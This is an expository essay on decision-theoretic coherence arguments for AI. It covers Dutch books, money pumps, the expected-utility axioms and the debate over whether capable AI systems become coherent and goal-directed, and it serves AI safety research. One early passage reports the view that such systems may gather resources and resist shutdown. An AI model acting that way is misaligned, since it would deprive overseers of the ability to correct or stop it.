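# Whether incoherent AI systems can be exploited, and whether greater capability makes them coherent

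## Coherence, Dutch books and money pumps explained

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. Most of the theory is about whether the agent's beliefs and desires are coherent, meaning that they fit together, and leaves open whether the beliefs are true or the desires good. A person has incoherent beliefs if they think rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain 50% likely, and incoherent preferences if they prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

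For more than fifteen years, writers on AI safety have used this theory to predict how advanced AI will behave. Thornley sets out their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* in order to attack it. The first premise is that an agent is liable to choose something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had, unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility (the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not make such choices. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser. People who accept this argument typically then expect such systems to be goal-directed, which means that they choose actions because those actions bring about some outcome, and change them when other actions would work better. They may also expect the systems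 to gather resources and resist being shut down.

That argument combines three questions that need separate answers: whether anyone can profit from an AI system's incoherence, whether greater capability reduces the incoherence, and whether coherence is evidence that a system has goals. A system might be exploitable in theory with nobody in a position to exploit it. It might also become more coherent for reasons unrelated to losing money.

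### A Dutch book in dollars

Suppose the agent that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance bets according to its beliefs. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bookmaker pays back $1. The agent loses ten cents whatever the weather, although it considered the price of each ticket fair.

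A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Each bet is acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, but together they are certain to lose the agent money. The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in the 1920s that a "cunning bettor" could make such a book against anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability.

A bookmaker can also exploit probabilities that are too low. If the agent gives rain 40% and no rain 50%, the bookmaker buys both tickets from it for 90 cents and collects $1. The inconsistency can also involve outcomes that aren't opposites. Suppose the agent gives a runner a 20% chance of gold, a 15% chance of silver and a 45% chance of gold or silver. The bookmaker sells it the "gold or silver" ticket for 45 cents and buys the two single tickets from it for a total of 35 cents. Whatever the result, the payouts cancel and the agent has lost ten cents.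 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets like these against an agent that breaks any of the basic laws of probability: no probability is below zero, a certain truth gets 100%, and the chance that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate chances.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned these recipes into a general result. He proved that a set of stated probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if it fits some probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Probabilities that fit at least one such distribution are called coherent. A bettor can therefore construct a Dutch book against any incoherent set, even if the inconsistency is hidden among dozens of numbers, but cannot construct one against a coherent set.

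The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that this is useful for testing AI, because one can check a model's probabilities for coherence from its answers alone, without waiting to learn whether it rained. The arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee, measures how incoherent the probabilities are. In the rain example it is five cents per dollar staked, counting a $1 ticket as a $1 stake. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so an agent that gives rain 1% and no rain 99% passes even if it is already pouring.

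An incoherent agent may also never suffer the loss it is open to. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists several ways this can happen: no clever bookmaker turns up, the agent declines to bet, or the bookmaker takes the wrong side of the bets and gives the agent a sure ten cents. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, adds that the trick works on a logically competent agent only if the agent decides about each offer separately. An agent that considered the two rain tickets together would see that they cost $1.10 and are certain to pay $1, and would refuse them even though its beliefs are incoherent. Considering offers together is fairly easy when they arrive at once, but much harder when they arrive over days or weeks.

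### A money pump

A similar trick works on preferences. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to trade A for C, $1 to trade C for B, and $1 to trade B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer, and its preferences give it no reason to refuse the same trades again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept.

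Cyclic preferences seem less silly in a concrete example than when the options are just letters. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic with three job offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Between neighbouring ranks, the academic prefers the more prestigious job because the difference in salary is small. Between the top and bottom ranks, the difference is large enough that the academic prefers the higher salary. These preferences form a cycle, so an unscrupulous dean can charge the academic $20 for each switch to a preferred offer. After three switches, the academic is back at the original offer and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

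The academic in the story never looks beyond the next trade. Gustafsson finds this standard version of the argument unconvincing because an agent that knew what offers were coming could stop trading partway through. He therefore builds more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents with foresight.

### Four axioms and one theorem

Preferences can go wrong in other ways besides cycles. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for choices among lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives good examples for them.

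Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. This is harder to satisfy when the options are very different. For example, an agent may have no preference between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, yet not consider them equally good. It then has a preferential gap. The test for a gap is whether the agent still has no preference after one of the options is slightly improved.

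Transitivity requires, for example, that if an agent likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok for a holiday, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, it also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The dean's victim has preferences that violate this requirement.

Independence requires that an agent's ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. An agent that likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam should also like a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as much as a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff. People often break this axiom without feeling foolish, and the best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

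| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 2 over Gamble 1 because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing when $2,400 is certain. Offered Gambles 3 and 4, the same people choose Gamble 3, since they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But in each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles. Without that column the two choices are identical, so by independence someone who chooses Gamble 2 should also choose Gamble 4.

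Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second and worse than a third, some lottery over the second and third is exactly as good as the first. Roughly, an agent would accept a small enough chance of any bad outcome in return for a modest gain. Many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10, but they will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of being killed.

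Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. In the holiday example, we can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then look for the lottery between them that the agent likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the agent's preferences fix the relative distances between utilities. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility is 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The mathematics is not in dispute, and *From Axioms to Algorithms*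 (Li, 2025) gives a proof that the Lean proof checker verifies line by line.

Preference coherence can therefore mean two things. The weaker standard requires completeness and transitivity, which are enough to give a single ranking of a finite set of options from worst to best. Fitting an expected utility function is a stricter standard that also requires independence and continuity. An experiment that finds no cycles in a model's choices has tested only part of the weaker standard. Any experiment covers a finite number of choices, and Andrews notes that conditions such as continuity have no content for a finite collection of options.

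The theorem contains no bookmaker, trades or losses, as Thornley insists, and this omission matters more for the argument about AI than what the theorem proves. It shows that preferences that obey the axioms fit a utility function, but it doesn't establish what happens to agents whose preferences do neither. De Finetti's theorem does concern sure losses, but it constrains only beliefs, so an agent with flawless probabilities can still have cyclic preferences. Getting from "incoherent agents lose" to "capable agents maximise expected utility" therefore takes a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and every such argument depends on assumptions about how the agent plans and chooses. Gustafsson, who defends these arguments, thinks he has compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but concedes that he has only something close to one for continuity.

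The theorem guarantees only that some utility function would describe the agent's choices. It doesn't show that this function exists inside the agent or that it is sensible.

### What is different about language models

Decision theorists usually have in mind a person with one memory and one set of opinions. A language model fits that description less well, because it can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

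Language models produce two kinds of probability, and it matters which kind a study has measured. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words add up to 100% by construction. But the model may write "60%" when asked the chance of rain and "50%" when asked the chance of no rain, because these figures are themselves text, and nothing in the model's construction makes them add up to 100%.

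A session is one conversation with a model, which by default has no access to its other conversations. If a bookmaker sells a model the rain ticket in one session and the no-rain ticket in another, the model has no record of the first purchase when it makes the second. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and performance generally improves when models can write more reasoning.

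This makes it less clear which of a model's answers should agree. Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model playing two different characters should hold the same opinions in both. But if the model answers the same betting problem differently when it is reworded, that still counts as a violation.

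### Five properties that go by similar names

Researchers who write about the coherence of AI systems have measured at least five things.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | A set of yes-or-no answers could all be true together | "Yes" to whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and "yes" to whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile |
| Probabilistic coherence | A set of stated probabilities fits at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes | Rain 60%, no rain 50% |
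| Preference coherence | A set of choices fits a single ranking of outcomes or, more strictly, an expected utility function | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Error-incoherence | The share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next instead of repeating | A different wrong answer on each attempt (a high share) |
| Long-task reliability | The ability to keep working toward an assigned end over many steps | A coding agent that sets out to fix a bug and drifts into redesigning the website |

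If we treat "yes" as a probability of 100% and "no" as 0%, a set of yes-or-no answers is logically consistent exactly when those probabilities are coherent.

Error-incoherence, unlike probabilistic coherence, requires a right answer to compare with. The term comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which measures one model's error over many answers to the same question, usually at least 30, and splits it into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Total error is bias squared plus variance, and error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes follow no pattern. Because error-incoherence is a share of total error, a model can make fewer errors than another and still score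 higher.

Two imaginary weather models show that a model can have one of these properties without another. In this example, the correct probability is 45% for rain tomorrow and 55% for no rain. A steady model gives 60% for rain and 50% for no rain in every session. A wavering model gives 60% for rain and 40% for no rain in half its sessions, and 30% and 70% in the other half.

On the rain question, both models are always 15 percentage points off, so both have a squared error of 225. The steady model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, which makes it perfectly coherent by that measure. The wavering model's answers average exactly 45%, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Yet the steady model pays $1.10 for a guaranteed dollar, while the wavering model's two figures add up to 100% in every session.

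A bookmaker who can move between sessions may still exploit the wavering model by selling it a rain ticket for 60 cents in one session and a no-rain ticket for 70 cents in another. The model then pays $1.30 for two tickets that together always return $1, a worse deal than the steady model ever accepts. Whether this loss shows incoherent beliefs depends on whether the two sessions count as one agent. De Finetti's theorem cannot be used to decide that, because it takes the set of probabilities as given.

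## The view that pressure from losses makes capable AI coherent

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, used the idea of sure losses to predict how such systems would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that self-improving systems of any design will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. He calls such tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteract them. His prediction concerns preference coherence in the strict sense, where preferences fit an expected utility function. This also involves probabilistic coherence, because the agent needs probabilities to weight the outcomes.

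Earlier theorists had started from axioms. Omohundro thought this a poor basis for predicting AI, since a system that had developed in some complicated way might not obey anybody's axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he starts instead from what it costs to break them. The argument that he and later writers built on this idea has four premises:

1. The agent cares about some outcomes.
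2. Incoherence costs it some of what it cares about.
3. The agent, its makers or its competitors can detect the cost.
4. Something then removes the incoherence.

If these hold, and keep holding as AI improves, more capable systems should be more coherent.

### Losses without a bookmaker

Incoherence can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it, so the second premise doesn't depend on a bookmaker. In Omohundro's example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley wastes fuel and time driving in circles.

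Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further on the website Arbital, where his *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a more serious example. A hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more people and have $900,000 left. In general, if his spending doesn't fit a consistent price per life, he could rearrange it to save more people, leaving aside complications with options too large for his remaining budget. Robert needn't have a price in mind. He may find the idea offensive and just adjust the budget until he sees no way to improve it.

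That argument assumes that Robert is maximising one known quantity. Yudkowsky drops the assumption in a story about fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing, however much she values oranges.

Yudkowsky also shows how a player could lose money through a version of Allais's choices. The player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin flip first decides whether the player gets anything. Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the certain $1 million. On heads the player will get nothing, and on tails they will get whatever the switch is set to. Before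 the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. Whichever way the coin lands, they end up with less money than if they had left the switch alone.

Yudkowsky says that his examples are not proofs. He bases his case on a large family of theorems, which he compares to spotlights all shining on the same structure, and argues that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denies that any of these theorems proves the claim the argument depends on.

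### Four routes from a loss to a repair

Omohundro relied most on **self-modification** as the route to coherence. He once watched a male bird mistake its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attack it for hours, coming back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors never encountered shiny bumpers. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, sees the same limitation in markets, where competitors create pressure to fix only the mistakes they are currently exploiting. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would also look for flaws that nobody had exploited yet.

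Suppose a purchasing agent examines its own preferences and finds that it ranks three suppliers in a cycle. It could replace those preferences with an explicit utility function, which gives each supplier a number. Ranking suppliers by these numbers can't produce a cycle, and Omohundro thinks the agent would lose little by making the change.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) sets out what would have to be true for an agent to change its incoherent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may be hard if its preferences aren't written down anywhere. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences and treat the loss as a reason to do so. An agent that likes every swap in the cycle might instead conclude that the money was well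 spent.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes a further drawback of breaking a cycle of preferences. He considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. To break the cycle, it could give the successor a preference for A over C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, while the original AI prefers C. Reversing either of the other preferences would likewise lead the successor to pay for an option the original AI likes less.

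Training can remove an incoherence that the system never detects. Suppose developers train a trading model by reinforcement learning and score each practice run by the cash left at the end. In some runs the model buys the rain and no-rain tickets for a total of $1.10 and loses ten cents. In others it buys neither and breaks even. Training makes the second behaviour more likely, even though nobody has taught the model probability theory. As Yudkowsky points out in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, it is enough for particular losses to be treated as problems.

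For losses in training to make a model coherent, the costly situation must come up, the loss must lower the model's score, and the model must sometimes try something better. The outcome also depends on what the developers want. AI Impacts notes that people reshape an AI system to serve their own preferences, so it is unclear whether coherence gives them any additional motive. A retailer that earned a fee on every exchange would have no reason to stop its shopping assistant from leading customers through a series of exchanges that ended with the item they started with.

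Users and markets could select for coherent AI systems. Suppose a travel assistant books a flight, pays a fee to switch to a train, then pays another fee to switch back to the flight. If customers notice the fees, they may move to a competing assistant, whose developer then has more money to build the next version. This selection favours coherence only if assistants differ in how coherent they are, customers see the losses and know what caused them, and the more coherent assistant is not much worse in other respects.

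The mathematician Warren Smith extends Omohundro's argument to whole societies in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008). He predicts that societies whose decisions don't fit a utility function will be outcompeted and die out. But majority voting has survived, though it can produce cyclic decisions even when every voter's preferences are coherent. In an example from Bales, three company directors rank three plans as follows.

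| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Majority voting can produce cycles, in which a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Many boards in highly competitive industries still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the cycles do little harm in practice or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He doesn't consider the comparison decisive, and a board is a loose analogy for an AI system, but the example shows that an organisation can survive strong competition without removing every possible cycle.

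A rival could use a money pump to exploit an incoherent agent. For example, a supplier's software might discover that a shopping agent has cyclic preferences over three products, and repeatedly charge it to swap one for another. The supplier would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the products to trade. This exploitation would make the agent's losses larger and easier to see, but would not by itself make the agent coherent. The agent would still have to rewrite itself, its developers would have to retrain it, or its owner would have to replace it or go out of business.

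Exploitation can also continue for a very long time. Smith mentions the anglerfish, which waves a lure that other fish still try to eat, presumably because a fish that ignored everything resembling food would go hungry. And a rival may have easier methods than a money pump. As Bales observes, people usually take advantage of one another through false information, superior knowledge or threats, and a perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all of these.

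Of the four routes, only self-modification could plausibly remove flaws that have never caused a loss. Omohundro's prediction of thorough coherence therefore depends heavily on AI systems being able to examine and rewrite themselves.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, or at least behave as if it did. Omohundro treats this as the limit that self-improving systems approach as they eliminate their irrationalities, but he adds that they will eliminate them only if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources".

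Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, and gives an example from mathematics. Suppose an agent gives a conjecture a 40% chance of being true. Someone then asks how likely it is that the conjecture is true and so is a lemma, a smaller result that would help to prove it. The agent sees how useful the lemma is and answers 60%. The answers are incoherent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. But they differ only because the agent thought of something new between the two questions.

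On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends a more modest version of this view, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to humans. If a violation of coherence is simple enough for a person to predict, a more capable agent could find it too, and would have reason to remove it if it did noticeable damage. He names possible exceptions. Some incoherence may be harmless and so not worth removing. Developers might also create a powerful system by running known algorithms with enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. He advises against safety plans that depend on AI coherence and have no other safeguards.

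The weak claim is that there is some pressure towards coherence. An AI Impacts page defends it for systems that already have preferences, but adds that the pressure may operate "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Katja Grace, the page's main author, also expects the pressure to make such systems more goal-directed, a further claim that other writers dispute.

The theorems don't show how strong the pressure is. Proving that some series of trades would hurt an agent doesn't establish how often anyone will offer those trades, how much the agent would lose or how hard the flaw would be to fix. Suppose a shopping agent falls into a loop that loses $60 once in every 10,000 purchases, an average of 0.6 cents per purchase. It also misreads the delivery charge on one purchase in 20, losing $2 each time, an average of 10 cents per purchase. Its developers would sensibly fix the delivery error first,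 and might never fix the loop. Bales thinks full immunity to money pumps probably isn't worth achieving, partly because developers could put the same effort into improving something else.

Greater capability may also create new incoherence. Bales cites observations that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. This may be because more intelligent agents make finer distinctions and have more complicated preferences, so they have more to keep consistent.

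The weak claim is much easier to defend than the strong one, but it is hard to test by itself. Its supporters can credit the pressure if AI systems become more coherent, or say that something else outweighed it if they don't. To test the claim, we need to know where the pressure should be greatest.

### What the view predicts about language models

Bales expects AI to come closest to coherence in the situations it is most likely to encounter, especially those where exploitation is a serious risk. The routes above suggest why. Training repeatedly corrects behavior that often leads to losses, but seldom or never corrects behavior that rarely does. Developers have limited time, so they will address large losses before small ones. Neither they nor their customers can respond to losses they don't notice.

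If losses make models coherent, a model trained to spend money should be more coherent about prices than about imaginary outcomes in a survey, where it loses nothing by contradicting itself. If models have coherent preferences about imaginary outcomes, losses on those questions can't be the cause. The coherence might have carried over from tasks where incoherence led to losses, or it might have another source, such as the text the models learned from.

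Simple violations, such as giving rain 60% and no rain 50%, should disappear well before complicated ones, such as large sets of probabilities whose incoherence only a computer can find. Models should also be more coherent within a conversation than between conversations, because a loss split between two conversations appears only when somebody compares the records, and a training process that scores each conversation separately would never compare them.

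The view would be hard to defend if successive generations of models handled thousands of similar deals with real money, and the newest still lost money to the same simple money pump as often as the oldest. This assumes that their developers could see the losses and cheaply train against them.

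## The view that agents can break the axioms and still avoid exploitation

Yudkowsky and others relied on theorems to show that any agent that departs from expected utility is open to avoidable losses. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cite shows this.

He states the claim in terms of dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Alice's fruit trades were a dominated strategy, since she could have kept what she had. Throughout this debate, "coherence" means preference coherence in the strict sense.

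### What the cited theorems prove

Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are later theorems similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they also involve no trades or losses. The main difference in Savage's theorem is that it derives probabilities from the agent's preferences, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given. Cox's theorem is only about beliefs, and it shows that degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities.

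Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. This is also true of a second kind of Dutch book argument, which concerns how beliefs change. A bookmaker can lead an agent into a sure loss if the agent updates its beliefs by any rule other than conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument requires. It covers policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. According to the theorem, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible situation a chance above zero. The proof involves representing each policy as a list of numbers, one for its utility in each situation, and finding probabilities that give the chosen policy the highest expected utility. An agent that can't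 rank all its outcomes has no single utility for each of them, so the proof doesn't apply to it. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the four axioms that the argument about AI is supposed to establish.

That leaves money-pump arguments, whose assumptions about how the agent plans may be false of AI systems.

### The dean's second attempt

The dean in Gustafsson's story profited from an academic who never looked past the next offer. Suppose instead that the academic knows the whole schedule in advance. They hold the full professorship. The dean will offer to swap it for the assistant professorship, then to swap that for the associate professorship, and finally to swap that for the full professorship at a charge of $20. (Charging only for the last swap makes the loss easier to follow.)

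The academic can use backward induction, reasoning from the last offer to the first. At the last offer they would pay the $20, because they prefer the full professorship to the associate one by more than that. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them a full professor with $20 less, while declining it would leave them an assistant professor. They prefer to be an assistant professor, so they will decline. The first offer is then a choice between the full and the assistant professorship, and they accept it. They end up in a job they prefer to the one they started with and have paid nothing, even though their preferences are still cyclic.

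Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump. He also accepts that a fair test must let the victim know everything the exploiter knows, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. With Rabinowicz, he designed another pump that meets this condition. The dean now makes these offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
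2. If the academic declines, swap the full professorship for the associate one.
3. If they decline again, swap the full professorship for the assistant one.

The academic would accept the third offer, because they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. Declining the second offer would therefore leave them with the assistant professorship. They prefer the associate one, so they would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would therefore leave them with the associate professorship. They would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so they accept the first offer and pay. Declining all three offers would have let them keep the full professorship for free, but they pay because they know they would accept the second.

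An academic without foresight would lose nothing. They would consider each offer alone, so they would refuse to pay for a job they already had, turn down the associate professorship and accept the assistant professorship. Each design therefore works against only one of the two kinds of planner.

Asking for the money first also removes an assumption from the argument. An earlier redesign, which repeated any offer the victim declined, worked only if the victim still trusted themselves to choose rationally later, even after choosing badly. The newer pump doesn't need this because the recommended choice comes first and ends the series of offers. A longer version makes the victim pay more than $1 million, provided that their preferences would stay cyclic if the same small sum were added to every option.

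The pump works only if the academic's preferences stay fixed and the academic would pay at least a little to satisfy them. The academic must also judge each offer only by what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this last assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and most of his dispute with Thornley is about it.

### The egg and the wedding album

Unlike cyclic preferences, a preferential gap often doesn't look like a mistake. In Thornley's example, an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make it prefer the egg.

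Even one gap violates completeness and so stops an agent from being an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. He concludes that if completeness fails, money pumps haven't established any of the others. This goes slightly too far, because Gustafsson's pumps for cycles and for a weak form of independence don't assume completeness. Gustafsson does need it to get from these results to the full axioms.

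The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps. The agent starts with the egg. It can swap the egg for the album, then pay $1 to swap back. It has no preference against either swap, because it can't rank the album against the egg or against the egg with a dollar less. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg again and is a dollar poorer.

But the agent could just as well decline either swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, and the egg with a dollar less is worse than the egg, so the policy rules out the second swap. The agent keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

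He also proves that, under certain assumptions, the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has given up the egg and must choose between P and Q. It prefers P, but the policy rules P out because P is worse than the egg. The agent therefore prefers the egg to P and P to Q. If its strict preferences are transitive, it also prefers the egg to Q. Both options are then worse than the egg, so an agent that knew the offers in advance would never have given up the egg, and the conflict can't arise.

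The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, that an agent should trade only for something strictly better than what it has. That also blocks Chang's pump, but the agent misses some gains. Suppose it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It would decline the first swap and never get the dollar.

### What the policy demands

The policy requires the agent to keep a record of what it has turned down and compare each new option with that record. In the egg example the record has one entry, but an agent that handled thousands of offers would need a long one. A commenter on Thornley's post asked whether such an agent might put the memory to better use. An agent that loses the record also loses its protection against exploitation, which could happen to a language model if the two offers came in separate sessions.

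It also requires a commitment, though a mild one when the agent's only fault is a gap in its preferences, because the policy then settles only choices that those preferences leave open. The commitment is stronger when preferences are cyclic. If the academic followed the same policy, they would refuse to pay the $20. They would then have to decline the associate professorship, which they like less than the full one minus $20, and the assistant professorship, which they like less than the associate one, so they would keep their job for free. But at the last offer they prefer the assistant professorship to the job they have, so the policy makes them choose against their own preference.

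Finally, the proof assumes that the agent knows which offers it will receive. Suppose it gives up the egg because it expects to be offered the egg plus $1, and then finds that its only options are the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2. The policy forbids both, but the agent has to take one. Thornley attributes this loss to the agent's false belief about the offers, and notes that an agent with complete preferences could lose in the same way.

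Another commenter found a case in which the original policy leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent turns down $20 because it prefers a lottery ticket, and the ticket wins nothing. If someone then offers $19 for the worthless ticket, the policy requires the agent to refuse, because $19 is worse than the $20 it turned down. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has not since learned how an uncertain option turned out.

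### A pump that relies on caution

Gustafsson has a further pump for gaps, in which the agent's preferences and a rule of caution compel it to pay. The agent again starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the matter:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The rule is to avoid moving on to a later choice if it might leave you with something worse than you could have now and can't bring you anything better. At the fourth offer, the agent can't rank the egg against the album minus $1, so it might choose either. Declining the third offer therefore risks getting the album minus $1, with no chance of anything better than the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. At the second offer, it can't rank the egg minus $2 against the album, so it might choose either. Declining the first offer therefore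 risks getting the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything better than the egg minus $1. So the agent pays $1 for an egg that it could have kept for free.

Thornley's policy removes both risks. An agent that has refused to pay $1 won't later pay $2, and one that has turned down the album won't later take the album minus $1. The agent therefore ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything.

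One commenter on Thornley's post also objected to the rule of caution. Suppose someone can't rank apples against bananas, and can have either a banana now or an apple with a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana instead. The rule requires them to take the banana, however small the risk. That would make sense if they valued the two fruits exactly equally, because any small drawback would then break the tie. But this person has a gap in their preferences, and small drawbacks don't settle a choice between options they can't rank. The objection seems strong, because the rule gives little weight to this difference between a gap and indifference.

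Gustafsson supports the rule with an argument as well as intuition. He argues that making both of Chang's swaps is irrational, and that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Decision-Tree Separability implies that the second swap isn't irrational, since the agent no longer has the egg and doesn't prefer the album, so the first must be. Someone who thinks that past offers can properly affect present choices can reject the appeal to Decision-Tree Separability.

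### Sticking to a plan

Philosophers call a more general form of this defence resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan it adopted even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. An academic who resolved to decline all the dean's offers and stuck to that plan would keep the full professorship without paying anything.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. One is to follow the plan while preferring to abandon it. He considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about. Another is to change one's preferences on adopting the plan. That would stop the dean from exploiting the academic, but if the academic has to give up cyclic preferences to avoid paying, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. A third is to make it impossible to abandon the plan, as Odysseus did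 when he had himself tied to the mast. But that requires an option the dean's original offers didn't include.

Two versions of this view depend on what else the agent might care about. It might want to be steadfast, or dislike paying for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson replies that a desire to be steadfast belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake. The chance to keep the job for free is a sunk cost once it has gone.

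Even if he is right about rationality, an AI system might still care about such things. Thornley made a related point to a commenter who thought that decision theory was only about outward behaviour. An agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and may change its behaviour, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Nobody can predict whether it will change without making some assumption about what it values.

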